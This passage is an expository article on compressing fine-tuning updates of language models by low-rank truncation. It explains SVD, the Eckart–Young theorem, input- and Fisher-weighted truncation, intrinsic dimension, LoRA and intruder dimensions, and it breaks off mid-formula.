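# Low-rank structure in fine-tuning updates and the accuracy lost when they are truncated

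## What a fine-tuning update is and what truncation saves

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large and general body of data. It makes the network better at a narrower job, such as sorting film reviews into good and bad, solving mathematics problems or holding a conversation. The training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. The update is the new weights minus the old ones. It has as many entries as the network has weights, so storing it takes as much room as storing a second network. Researchers can make it much smaller by splitting the update of each weight matrix into components ordered by strength and keeping only a few of the strongest. Adding these to the original weights often gives a model that scores close to the fine-tuned one, though how close varies a good deal with the model and the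 task.

### Weight matrices and the update

Most language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced and tested on machine translation. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer receives a vector, or list of numbers, for every token (a word or word fragment) in the text. An attention step mixes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, or MLP, then processes each token separately.

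Nearly all the arithmetic in both steps is matrix multiplication. Attention uses four matrices. The query and key projections determine how much each token draws on every other token, the value projection supplies what it draws, and the output projection carries the result back into the token's vector. Current MLPs use three matrices. The gate and up projections widen the vector, typically by a factor of two to four, and the down projection narrows it again (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026, *Tensor Methods for Language Models*). The MLPs usually hold about two thirds of a model's weights. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) measures these seven matrices in each layer, which gives 168 matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and 252 in the larger Qwen3-8B.

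Pretraining is the first and longest round of training, and it produces the base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports training times for an open model with 32 billion weights. Training the base model took about 47 days, most of them spent on 5.5 trillion tokens of text, and turning it into a model that reasons step by step took about nine more. The same family of base models was also used to make a version for direct conversation and, at a smaller size, several versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

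In full fine-tuning every weight may change. For a matrix W the update is

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base),

one such matrix for each projection in each layer. The subtraction makes sense only if the second model really started from the first, and public releases do not always make that easy to establish. Altaf compared the fine-tuned release of OLMo 2 1B with the main published version of its base model and found a cosine similarity of 0.00, the value for unrelated weights. A checkpoint from a side branch of the base model's repository gave 0.995. Number formats can also spoil the measurement. In Altaf's first training runs, which stored weights in a 16-bit format, rounding erased small changes, and 77–98% of the weights never moved.

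### Why people want small updates

*DeltaZip* (Yao, Hu and Klimovic, 2023) describes providers that run a popular base model beside many fine-tuned versions of it, some from customers and some from the public. Demand for the fine-tuned versions is low and irregular. In the traffic figures the paper cites, the base model Llama-3.1-70B handled about a billion tokens a day, two of its better-known variants about 100 million each, and two others fewer than 10 million. Giving each version its own processors leaves many of them idle for long stretches, while swapping versions in and out of a shared pool makes users wait for a whole model to load. Frequent releases add to the problem because every new checkpoint is another full set of weights to store and load (*Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates*, 2025).

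Storing the base model once, with only a compressed update for each fine-tuned version, can save space. *D-QRELO* (2026), a paper on one compression method, gives formulas for the storage required. If a model has M weights, K separate fine-tuned models take K × M numbers. One base model plus K updates, each compressed to a fraction ρ of its full size, takes (1 + ρK) × M. With twenty versions and ρ = 0.05, this takes as much storage as two full models instead of twenty. With a single version, it saves nothing unless the base model would be stored anyway.

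Sharing the base model also speeds up serving. A fine-tuned matrix turns an input x into (W + ΔW)x, which equals Wx + ΔWx. A server can therefore compute Wx for the users of all versions in one batch, then add each user's own ΔWx. DeltaZip works this way, although it shrinks its updates by rounding numbers and setting entries to zero, not by truncation. Yao and colleagues measured its throughput at 2 to 12 times that of their baseline, the open-source serving program vLLM.

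Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also produces a small update. It freezes the base weights and trains only a product of two thin matrices that is added to them. Yao and colleagues cite comparisons in which LoRA roughly matched full fine-tuning at writing database queries but did worse on mathematics and code, which is one reason to train every weight and compress afterwards. Ryu, Seo and Yoo (2023) give a practical reason in *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals*. Compressing after training lets people choose the size of the stored update for each layer at that point, whereas LoRA requires that choice before training.

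The entries of an update tend to be small. Yao and colleagues plotted a query matrix from Llama-2-7b, the same matrix from its chat-tuned descendant Vicuna-7b, and the difference between them. The difference had a much narrower range and fewer outliers. Small entries help with rounding, but whether a few components can approximate the whole update depends on how its magnitude is distributed over directions, not on the size of its entries. A matrix of tiny random numbers, for example, has no dominant components.

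### A matrix as a sum of components

A matrix A with m rows and n columns turns an input vector of n numbers into an output vector of m numbers. The singular value decomposition (SVD) expresses any such matrix as a sum

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ, with r the smaller of m and n.

Each term, called a singular component, has an input direction v (a unit vector with n entries), an output direction u (a unit vector with m entries) and a strength σ, the singular value, which is never negative. Given an input x, the component multiplies how far x extends along v by σ and adds that multiple of u to the output. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. By convention, the strongest component comes first. Some papers write the input vector to the left of the matrix, which swaps the roles of u and v but doesn't change the singular values.

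A two-by-two matrix is enough to show the decomposition at work. Boston University's *SVD*, a set of lecture notes, uses the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), three times as long, and leaves the input (1, −1) exactly as it was. Those two inputs are perpendicular, so they give the directions of the two components, and the singular values are 3 and 1. In this symmetric case u and v coincide. Scaling the directions to length 1 and multiplying out gives

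```
2  1       1.5  1.5       0.5  −0.5
1  2   =   1.5  1.5   +  −0.5   0.5
```

where the first matrix on the right is the component of strength 3 and the second is the component of strength 1.

A matrix's spectrum is the list of its singular values from largest to smallest, and its rank is the number of them that are not zero. The two-by-two matrix above has rank 2, the highest possible for its size, so it has full rank. Altaf notes that fine-tuning updates also have full rank in this strict sense. When researchers call an update "low-rank", they mean that it is close to a matrix of low rank.

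Truncation to rank k keeps the k components with the largest singular values and sets the others, called the tail, to zero. No other matrix of rank k comes closer to the original in total squared error. Truncating the example to rank 1 leaves a matrix whose entries are all 1.5.

How much of the matrix survives has a simple measure. The squares of a matrix's entries add up to the same total as the squares of its singular values; this total is the matrix's energy. In the example, 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, and 9 + 1 = 10. The energy share of a truncation is

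(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²),

so the rank-1 version of the example has an energy share of 90%. Squaring favours the strong components. Adding up the singular values without squaring them would give 3 out of 4, or 75%, and some of the measures in the literature do use unsquared values.

### What the components cost to store

One component of an m by n matrix consists of m numbers for u, n numbers for v and one for σ. Keeping k of them therefore takes

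k(m + n + 1)

numbers in place of the mn entries of the full matrix, a count that University of Chicago's *CAPP 30271 — Lecture 24* derives in the same way. Multiplying σ into u beforehand would save the extra 1. Ryu and colleagues budget k(m + n) numbers per matrix, which leaves out the k singular values, although their method stores those as well; next to the two sets of vectors they take up almost no room.

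The attention matrices of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model are 4,096 by 4,096. Each has 16,777,216 entries, and each component of its update takes 8,193 numbers to store.

| Components kept | Share of all components | Numbers stored | Share of the full update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 8,193 | 0.05% |
| 32 | 0.8% | 262,176 | 1.6% |
| 123 | 3% | 1,007,739 | 6% |
| 512 | 12.5% | 4,194,816 | 25% |
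| 2,048 | 50% | 16,779,264 | 100.01% |

At rank 2,048, the components take slightly more storage than the original matrix, so truncation saves space only when it keeps fewer than half of them. For a square matrix, the share of storage is about twice the share of components, so keeping 3% of the components compresses the update to about 6% of its size. Published results sometimes give the share of components and sometimes the share of storage. Long, narrow matrices need less storage for the same share of components. Keeping a fraction f of the components takes f(m + n + 1) divided by the longer side, as a share of the original storage. For an MLP matrix four times as long as it is wide, 3% of the components therefore take about 3.75% of the storage.

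The storage a truncated update needs depends only on the shape of the matrix and on k, but the share of energy it keeps also depends on the spectrum. Keeping 32 of 4,096 components takes 1.6% of the full update's storage. Those 32 would hold 0.8% of the energy if all the singular values were equal, and might hold nearly all of it if the spectrum fell off steeply.

The disk space saved depends on the storage ratio, which is the number of bits in the compressed update divided by the number in the full update. This ratio can be much lower than the ratio of stored numbers, because many methods also round the stored vectors. Storing the 32 components with 4 bits per number, instead of the 16 used in the full update, lowers the storage ratio from 1.6% to 0.4%. Some parts of a model may still have to be stored in full. Ryu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model for classifying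 text, and had to store each task's new output classifier in full because the base model had no corresponding weights to subtract.

Truncating the fine-tuned matrix itself works far less well than truncating its update. Ryu and colleagues tried both on RoBERTa-Large and found that removing a fifth of the rank changed the model's internal outputs substantially when they truncated the full weights, but not when they truncated the updates. This is partly because truncating an update can introduce an error no larger than the update itself, which is small compared with the weights. Even discarding the whole update leaves a working base model.

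### Measuring what a truncated model keeps

Because the base model is what remains when nothing of the update is kept, it is also the right zero point for scores. Suppose that a base model answers 80% of a test's questions correctly, the fine-tuned model 90%, and the fine-tuned model with truncated updates 84%. The truncated model has retained 84/90, or 93%, of the fine-tuned accuracy, which sounds like a small loss. But fine-tuning added ten points and truncation kept four of them. The share of gain retained,

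(truncated score − base score) / (fine-tuned score − base score),

is 40%. Had the base model scored 10% instead, the same 84% would represent 74 of the 80 points gained, a share of 92.5%. The accuracy retained is 93% either way.

The share of gain also has weaknesses. It is unreliable when fine-tuning gained little. If the whole gain is one point, a half-point measurement error in the truncated model's score changes the share by 50 percentage points. The share is above 100% when the truncated model outscores the fine-tuned one, and below zero when the truncated model scores worse than the base model. Models such as RoBERTa have no natural base score on a classification task, because they cannot perform it until someone attaches and trains a classifier.

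Energy share describes a matrix and share of gain describes performance on a task, and neither determines the other. In the two-by-two example, the rank-1 truncation has 90% of the energy. It maps the input (1, 1) to (3, 3), as the full matrix does, but it maps (1, −1) to zero, while the full matrix gives (1, −1). Whether the missing 10% matters depends on which inputs the matrix receives, and the spectrum contains no information about that. The natural way to test whether fine-tuning concentrates its changes in a few directions is to compare the spectra of updates with those of random matrices of the same shape. Finding out how much accuracy truncation loses requires running the truncated model on a task.

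It is harder to explain why the pattern arises. In *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures*, Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026) sort the phenomena called "low-rank structure" in deep learning into those found in weights, adapters, gradients and activations. A LoRA adapter has low rank because its designer limited the rank. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, so any concentration in its updates has to come from the training process, the data or the base model. They report that the mathematical theory of how such structure emerges is almost entirely limited to deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps of a transformer.

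## What the Eckart–Young theorem guarantees and what it does not

Truncation keeps the strongest components of an update because of a general result about matrices. Eckart and Young (1936) derived it in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank* for a problem in psychology, where tables of test scores had a row for each test and a column for each person. The theory behind the tests was that a few underlying abilities explain most of the scores, so a low-rank matrix should come close to the table. Eckart and Young worked out which low-rank matrix is closest and how far it is from the table, though they warned that the arithmetic might be prohibitive.

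### The theorem

Two measures of distance are commonly used to define "closest". The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of its energy, the sum of its squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix multiplies the length of any input, which equals the largest singular value, σ₁.

Let A have singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, and let Aₖ be its truncation to rank k. Then for every matrix B of rank k or less,

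‖A − B‖ ≥ ‖A − Aₖ‖

in both norms. The error of the truncation is

√(σₖ₊₁² + … + σᵣ²) in the Frobenius norm, and σₖ₊₁ in the spectral norm.

The Frobenius error is the square root of the energy in the tail. Divided by the Frobenius norm of the whole matrix, it equals √(1 − energy share). An energy share of 90% therefore means a relative error of about 32%, and reducing the relative error to 10% requires an energy share of 99%.

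Eckart and Young proved the Frobenius version. Li and Strang, in *An elementary proof of Mirsky's low rank approximation theorem*, credit Erhard Schmidt with publishing it earlier, in a 1907 paper on integral equations. In 1960 Leon Mirsky extended the result to every unitarily invariant norm, meaning any norm that stays the same when the inputs or outputs of the matrix are rotated. Such norms depend only on the singular values, as Higham (2021) explains in *What Is a Unitarily Invariant Norm?* The sum of the singular values is another example. The same truncation gives the best rank-k matrix in all of these norms.

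### Why no other matrix comes closer

Textbook proofs often rely on other theorems. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), for instance, uses von Neumann's trace inequality for the Frobenius case. Li and Strang's proof needs little more than the fact from school algebra that a homogeneous linear system with more unknowns than equations has a nonzero solution.

Take the spectral norm first. Let B be any matrix of rank k or less, and look only at inputs that mix the k + 1 strongest input directions of A:

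z = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖ₊₁vₖ₊₁.

Because B has rank at most k, the requirement Bz = 0 amounts to at most k separate equations in the k + 1 unknowns a₁, …, aₖ₊₁. Some z other than zero satisfies them, and scaling makes its length 1. On this input B contributes nothing, so the error matrix A − B gives the same output as A:

(A − B)z = Az = a₁σ₁u₁ + … + aₖ₊₁σₖ₊₁uₖ₊₁.

The output directions u are perpendicular, so the squared length of this output is a₁²σ₁² + … + aₖ₊₁²σₖ₊₁². Each of these singular values is at least σₖ₊₁ and the squares of the a's add up to 1, so the output has length at least σₖ₊₁. For any B, the error therefore scales some input by a factor of at least σₖ₊₁. The truncation's error consists of the tail components, the largest of which has singular value σₖ₊₁, so no B has a smaller error than the truncation.

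The Frobenius norm depends on all the singular values of the error. Call them ξ₁ ≥ ξ₂ ≥ …, with input directions y₁, y₂, …. The same argument shows that ξⱼ ≥ σₖ₊ⱼ for every j. This time, mix the k + j strongest input directions of A, and require both that Bz = 0 and that z be perpendicular to y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁. That makes at most k + j − 1 equations in k + j unknowns, so again there is a solution of length 1. The error's output on it is at least σₖ₊ⱼ long, by the reasoning above. It is also at most ξⱼ long, because z avoids the error's j − 1 strongest input directions. Squaring these inequalities and adding them up gives

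ξ₁² + ξ₂² + … ≥ σₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₂² + … + σᵣ²,

and the right-hand side is the squared error of the truncation.

In the Frobenius norm, truncation gives the only closest matrix of rank at most k exactly when σₖ is larger than σₖ₊₁. For example, both singular values of the two-by-two identity matrix are 1, so keeping any one direction leaves the same error of 1. When σₖ and σₖ₊₁ are nearly equal, the closest matrix is unique, but a slight change in the update can alter which directions are kept, with hardly any effect on the error. In the spectral norm, there are usually many closest matrices even without a tie.

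### The two-by-two example again

Truncating the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) to rank 1 discards its component of strength 1, whose entries are all 0.5 or −0.5. The squares of these four entries add up to 1, so the Frobenius error is 1. The spectral error is also 1, since only one component is missing. The spectral error would stay at 1 if the retained component had any strength from 2 to 4 instead of 3, because the error in that component would be at most 1. Only a strength of 3 minimises the Frobenius error.

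The truncated matrix retains 90% of the energy, yet it maps the input (1, −1), which the full matrix leaves unchanged, to zero. If a layer received only multiples of that input, truncation would remove the matrix's entire output. The spectral version of the theorem guarantees that for any input x, the output is off by at most σₖ₊₁ times the length of x. For (1, −1), this bound equals the length of the full matrix's output, so losing all of it is consistent with the theorem.

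Mirsky's generalisation covers norms that stay the same under every rotation of the inputs. Such norms treat all input directions alike, but the inputs of a trained network are far from evenly spread. Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* that truncation may discard small weights that matter because they multiply very active inputs.

Conversely, a low energy share can make a truncation look more damaging than it is. Suppose a 4,096 by 4,096 update has 32 components of strength 1 and 4,064 of strength 0.1. Keeping the 32 strong ones retains only 44% of the energy, because the weak ones are so numerous. Yet if half of an input's squared length lies along the 32 strong input directions, the retained part of the output is ten times as long as the lost part. *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (2015) cites a warning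 by the mathematician Joel Tropp that Frobenius-norm error bounds are "typically vacuous", and prefers to look at the spectral norm as well in such cases.

Energy share is convenient because it can be computed from the weights before and after fine-tuning, without any data. *Delta-SVD* (2025), a method for compressing personalised image generators, can keep adding components to a layer's update until they reach a chosen energy share, without using the pictures from fine-tuning.

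### Truncating for the inputs a layer receives

With a sample of inputs, one can minimise the error in a layer's output instead of the error in its weights. *QERA* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2024) gives a full derivation for a related problem, correcting the error that rounding introduces into a weight matrix. The same derivation applies to updates if ΔW replaces the rounding error.

Let B be the low-rank replacement for ΔW, and write P = ΔW − B for the error. On an input x the output is off by Px, so the quantity to minimise is the average of |Px|² over the inputs. All that matters about the inputs is their second-moment matrix

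M = average of xxᵀ,

whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of input coordinates i and j. The squared length |Px|² is the sum of the diagonal entries of PxxᵀPᵀ. Averaging over inputs turns this into the sum of the diagonal entries of PMPᵀ. Now let S be the square root of M, the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues for which SS = M. Then PMPᵀ = (PS)(PS)ᵀ, and its diagonal entries add up to the sum of the squared entries of PS. Therefore

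average of |ΔWx − Bx|² = ‖ΔW S − B S‖², in the Frobenius norm.

This is the original problem again, with ΔW S as the matrix to approximate. If S has an inverse, multiplying by it never changes a matrix's rank, so BS can be any matrix of rank k or less. The Eckart–Young theorem then supplies the answer in three steps:

1. Multiply the update by S to get ΔW S.
2. Truncate ΔW S to rank k.
3. Multiply the result by the inverse of S.

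The average squared output error is the sum of the squared singular values that the second step discards. The result is still k pairs of vectors, so it takes no more storage than ordinary truncation, but in general it is not a selection from the components of ΔW.

In the two-by-two example, suppose that the inputs vary four times as much along (1, −1) as along (1, 1), with root-mean-square sizes of 4 and 1. The matrices M, S and ΔW S are then

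```
 8.5  −7.5        2.5  −1.5        3.5  −0.5
−7.5   8.5       −1.5   2.5       −0.5   3.5
```

ΔW S has singular values 4 along (1, −1) and 3 along (1, 1), so the two components have swapped order. Truncating ΔW S to rank 1 and undoing the multiplication by S gives the matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which is the weak component of the original update and has 10% of its energy. This approximation has an average squared output error of 9, compared with 16 for the ordinary truncation, which keeps 90% of the energy.

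In practice, S may have no inverse, or one so large that it magnifies numerical errors. Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Sum SVD*, prevent this by adding a small constant to the diagonal of M. They also replace the symmetric square root with a triangular factor, which gives the same minimum and is easier to invert. An approximation that needs less computation ignores correlations between input coordinates and multiplies each column of the update by the root-mean-square size of the corresponding coordinate. Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption that these correlations are negligible on LLaMA-3-8B and found that it holds for most layers, especially in the MLPs, but fails for some attention layers.

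Their rounding experiments show that reducing weight error can fail to improve a model. They rounded the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B to about three bits each, which raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.55 to 18.96. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) They then added back a rank-64 truncation of the rounding error, which by the Eckart–Young theorem reduces weight error as much as any correction of that rank can. This raised perplexity slightly, to 19.29. A correction of the same rank chosen to minimise output error lowered it to 11.39, and the approximation that needs less computation lowered it to 11.73.

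The contrast is even larger for whole weight matrices. *Dobi-SVD* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) truncated the weights of Llama-7B at a setting that leaves 80% of the parameters, and perplexity rose from 5.68 to 20,061. Truncating the layers' outputs at the same setting raised it only to 6.36. The comparison somewhat favors output truncation, because it can choose new directions for each batch of text, while a stored matrix must use the same directions for every input.

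The benefit for fine-tuning updates looks more modest. *Skill Weaving* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used updates to Llama-3.1-8B to compare plain truncation with ASVD, which scales each input coordinate by its average size before truncating. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the base model scored 51.9 and the fine-tuned model 67.8. Plain truncation scored 61.0, keeping 57% of the gain, and ASVD scored 62.3, keeping 65%. On MBPP, a test of short Python programs, they kept 60% and 81%. ASVD's scaling is a rule of thumb, so these figures don't show what the exact solution would achieve.

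The choice of sample also matters. *Dynamic Context-oriented Decomposition for Task-aware Low-rank Adaptation with Less Forgetting* (2025) reports dropping the 1,024 weakest components of each weight matrix after weighting by 256 text samples. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 6.35 when the samples came from the same collection and 8.69 when they came from the Penn Treebank. The number of samples made little difference. A truncation fitted to mathematics problems may therefore work poorly for conversation, whereas plain truncation is fitted to neither.

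### Weighting by the effect on the loss

Minimising output error still treats every direction of a layer's output as equally important. Fisher weighting uses gradients to estimate how much an error in each weight would raise the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For each weight, it takes the gradient of the loss on many examples, squares it and averages the results. The average approximates the curvature of the loss in that weight, so a high value means that even a small error there is costly. If Fᵢⱼ is this value for the entry in row i and column j, the aim is to make

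the sum of Fᵢⱼ(ΔWᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ)² over all entries

as small as possible. Eckart and Young had explicitly given every entry equal weight, and their solution depends on it. Multiplying a matrix by an invertible one preserves its rank, but multiplying its entries by separate weights does not. The all-ones matrix has rank 1, for example, and weighting its entries by 2, 1, 1 and 2 produces the familiar matrix of rank 2. The general problem has no formula for its solution. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WSVD*, who apply such weights to the base weights of models that process images and text, adjust the two thin factors by further training until the weighted error stops falling.

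With coarser weights, the closed-form solution applies again. FWSVD, an earlier method, gives each row a single Fisher weight, so it can scale the rows, truncate the SVD and undo the scaling. *LSVD* (2026) multiplies the matrix on both sides, with one factor built from the layer's inputs and the other from its gradients. Half the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values then estimates the increase in loss.

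### From one layer to a whole model

The best approximation of every layer does not necessarily give the best model. Zhang and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-base with LoftQ, a method that alternates between rounding the weights and truncating the remaining error. More rounds lowered the weight error in every layer but sometimes raised the error in the model's final output. Rank-16 corrections also gave a larger output error than rank-4 corrections whenever LoftQ ran for two to five rounds.

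The layers act in sequence, so an error in an early layer changes the inputs of every later one. A second-moment matrix measured on the uncompressed model then no longer describes those inputs exactly. Later layers may also magnify some errors, cancel some, and be insensitive to others. Truncating each layer separately does not account for these effects or determine how to divide a rank budget among layers.

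Removing a component can also improve the model. Abbasi and colleagues use the gradient of the loss to estimate the effect of each removal. For a component σuvᵀ of the weighted matrix, the predicted change in loss is −σuᵀHv, where H is the gradient in the same weighted coordinates. If uᵀHv is positive, dropping the component should lower the loss, even though it increases the reconstruction error. The estimate is linear, so it is less reliable for large components, but it shows how a truncated model can score higher than the fine-tuned model it approximates.

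Accuracy also depends on how close each decision was, because it counts only final answers. If a classifier scores the right label at 5 and the runner-up at 2, an error that narrows the gap from 3 to 1 leaves the answer correct. If the gap is only 0.1, a much smaller error can change the answer. A large loss of energy may therefore reduce accuracy very little, as with Amazon's Nova models, while a small loss may lower it considerably on a task with many close decisions.

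## Training a low-rank update from the start: intrinsic dimension and LoRA

The low-rank idea grew out of the question of why models with hundreds of millions of weights can learn a new task from only a few thousand labelled examples. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning has to determine far fewer values than the model has weights.

### Fine-tuning in a random subspace

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this with a measure that Chunyuan Li and colleagues had proposed in 2018. String all of a model's weights together into one vector θ with D entries, and write it as

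θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ holds the base weights, z is a list of d numbers and P is a fixed random matrix that turns d numbers into D. Training adjusts only z. It starts at zero, so the model starts as the base model, and every change it makes stays inside a randomly chosen d-dimensional slice of the space of weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which such training works well enough. Aghajanyan and colleagues set the bar at 90% of the score that full fine-tuning reaches. If full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%.

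For RoBERTa-Large, a dense P with d = 1,000 would take 1.42 terabytes to store, so they used a structured random transform that needs very little memory. They also used one of the d numbers per layer to scale that layer's share of the change. For each model and dataset, they did 100 training runs, with d between 10 and 10,000. MRPC has about 3,700 training examples for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and QQP has about 363,000 for the same task with pairs of questions.

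| Model | Intrinsic dimension, MRPC | Intrinsic dimension, QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has 355 million weights, but training 207 numbers was enough to reach 90% of the full fine-tuning score on MRPC. Such counts are upper bounds, because a subspace chosen for the task could be smaller than a random one. The 90% threshold is lenient because it includes accuracy a model could get by guessing. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing scores 50%, so if full fine-tuning scores 85%, a model that meets the threshold at 76.5% has kept only 76% of the gain over guessing.

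Larger models had lower intrinsic dimensions. Aghajanyan and colleagues found the same trend on MRPC across a wide range of public models, but those models also differed in how they were pretrained, and pretraining models of many sizes the same way would have taken too much compute. Their evidence on the effect of pretraining avoids this problem because it comes from a single model. They trained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension kept falling, although pretraining never used the data for those tasks.

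An update can have a small intrinsic dimension without having low rank. When a random direction in the space of weights is split into the model's separate matrices, each piece is a random matrix, which has full rank. The 207-number update therefore typically changes each matrix in all of its directions. A rank-1 update, by contrast, takes 2,048 numbers for a single 1,024 by 1,024 matrix. The experiment showed that a few numbers can describe a good update, but it did not show whether such an update has low rank.

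### LoRA

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, made the step from dimension to rank. They took the work on intrinsic dimension as their inspiration and hypothesised that the update to each matrix has a low "intrinsic rank". Their method builds that limit into training. For a base matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns, the adapted matrix is

W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B is m by r, A is r by n, and α is a constant that sets the scale. Training leaves W₀ alone and changes only A and B. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so the update is zero at first. Because A reduces every input to r numbers before B expands them again, the update can never have a rank above r.

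The two factors hold r(m + n) numbers. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model on which Hu and colleagues ran their largest tests, has 96 layers, and its attention matrices are 12,288 by 12,288. Rank 4 on the query and value projections gives

2 × 96 × 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) ≈ 18.9 million

numbers, about 0.01% of the model's 175 billion weights. The stored file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Adding BA into W₀ after training gives a model that runs as fast as the original.

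LoRA also preserved accuracy. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-3 scored 40.6% with a few examples in the prompt, 89.5% after full fine-tuning and 91.3% with a rank-1 LoRA on the query and value projections. On WikiSQL, which tests writing database queries, full fine-tuning scored 73.8%. The table gives LoRA's WikiSQL accuracy at five ranks. Repeated runs vary by about half a point.

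| Matrices adapted | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 68.8 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| Query and value | 73.4 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
| All four attention matrices | 74.1 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 |

LoRA's performance depended far more on which matrices it adapted than on the rank. Hu and colleagues did not expect this to hold for every task. For a task in a language the base model had not seen in pretraining, they thought retraining the whole model could certainly outperform LoRA with a small rank.

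They also checked whether a larger rank finds more useful directions. They trained one LoRA at rank 8 and another at rank 64 from the same base model, took the SVD of each A, and compared the spaces that the strongest input directions span. If U holds the top i directions of one run as columns and V the top j directions of the other, the overlap is

‖UᵀV‖² / min(i, j), in the Frobenius norm.

The overlap is 1 when one space contains the other and 0 when they are perpendicular. For i = j = 1, it is the squared cosine of the angle between two directions, which averages less than 0.0001 for random directions in 12,288 dimensions. In the middle layer of GPT-3, the two runs shared one direction with an overlap above 0.5, while the remaining directions overlapped little. Hu and colleagues concluded that these other directions might be mostly noise from training, which would explain why rank 1 did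 so well. Two rank-64 runs with different random seeds also shared several directions, more in the query matrix than in the value matrix.

### Why a good low-rank update does not make truncation safe

These experiments show that some low-rank update is good enough for the tasks tested. Full fine-tuning may reach the same accuracy with a very different update, since many settings of the weights can fit the same examples. Even if a fully trained update has a few strong components, they are not necessarily the ones that improve accuracy on the task.

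A two-by-two case shows the gap. Suppose a task requires only that the update turn the input (1, 0) into (1, 0), and that the layer never receives any other input. Both of these matrices do so:

```
1  0        1  0
0  0        0  3
```

The matrix on the left has rank 1, so a low-rank solution exists. If training happens to end at the matrix on the right, truncating it to rank 1 keeps the component of strength 3 and discards the one of strength 1. The result maps (1, 0) to zero, so the whole benefit of fine-tuning is lost.

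Successful truncation does prove that a good low-rank update exists, because the truncated update is one. A disappointing LoRA run is only weak evidence about truncation, because training two thin factors may fail to find a good low-rank update even when one exists.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, trained RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks with both methods and reached similar accuracy on most of them. On MNLI, full fine-tuning scored 87.5%, LoRA at rank 1 scored 86.8% and LoRA at rank 8 scored 87.0%. However, the updates from full fine-tuning had an effective rank above 400, out of a maximum of 768, while a rank-8 LoRA update cannot exceed rank 8.

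Effective rank counts the directions in a matrix without a hard cutoff, giving less weight to weaker ones. It is calculated by scaling the singular values to sum to 1, computing their entropy as if they were probabilities, and taking the exponential of the result. If k components are equally strong and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. A matrix with a few dominant components can still have a high effective rank, because a long tail of weak components can add a lot to the entropy. The earlier example of an update with 32 strong components and 4,064 weak ones has an effective rank of about 3,700, although the strong components hold 44% of its energy.

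Shuttleworth and colleagues then looked at the SVD of the whole fine-tuned matrix, base weights included. They call one of its singular vectors an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the base matrix is below a threshold such as 0.5. This is possible in a space with many dimensions, where a vector spread evenly over 768 perpendicular directions has a similarity of only 0.04 with each. Among the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in each matrix, LoRA produced many intruders, at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa and up to at least 256 in the LLaMA2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues trained on code and mathematics. Full fine-tuning produced almost none and slightly adjusted the strong directions already in the base matrix.

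To test the intruders' effect, they shrank the strongest one in each matrix and retested the model. In a rank-8 RoBERTa model trained on QQP, reducing these intruders to 70% of their strength left accuracy unchanged and reduced forgetting (the rise in loss on pretraining text caused by fine-tuning) by a third. Shrinking a base direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. The tasks did depend on the intruders to some extent, since reducing them to 10% lowered accuracy by 3.3% in that model and by 18.7% in a rank-1 model trained on MNLI. At least in LoRA updates, a component's strength is a poor guide to how much of it is needed for the task.

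Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong a component has to be before it creates an intruder. Add a component θuvᵀ with random directions to a base matrix. While θ is small, the component blends into the existing spectrum. Beyond a critical strength, a new singular value breaks away above the old ones, and its directions lie close to u and v. For a square base matrix the critical strength is

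θ* = 1/φ(z), where φ(z) = average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) over the base matrix's singular values σᵢ,

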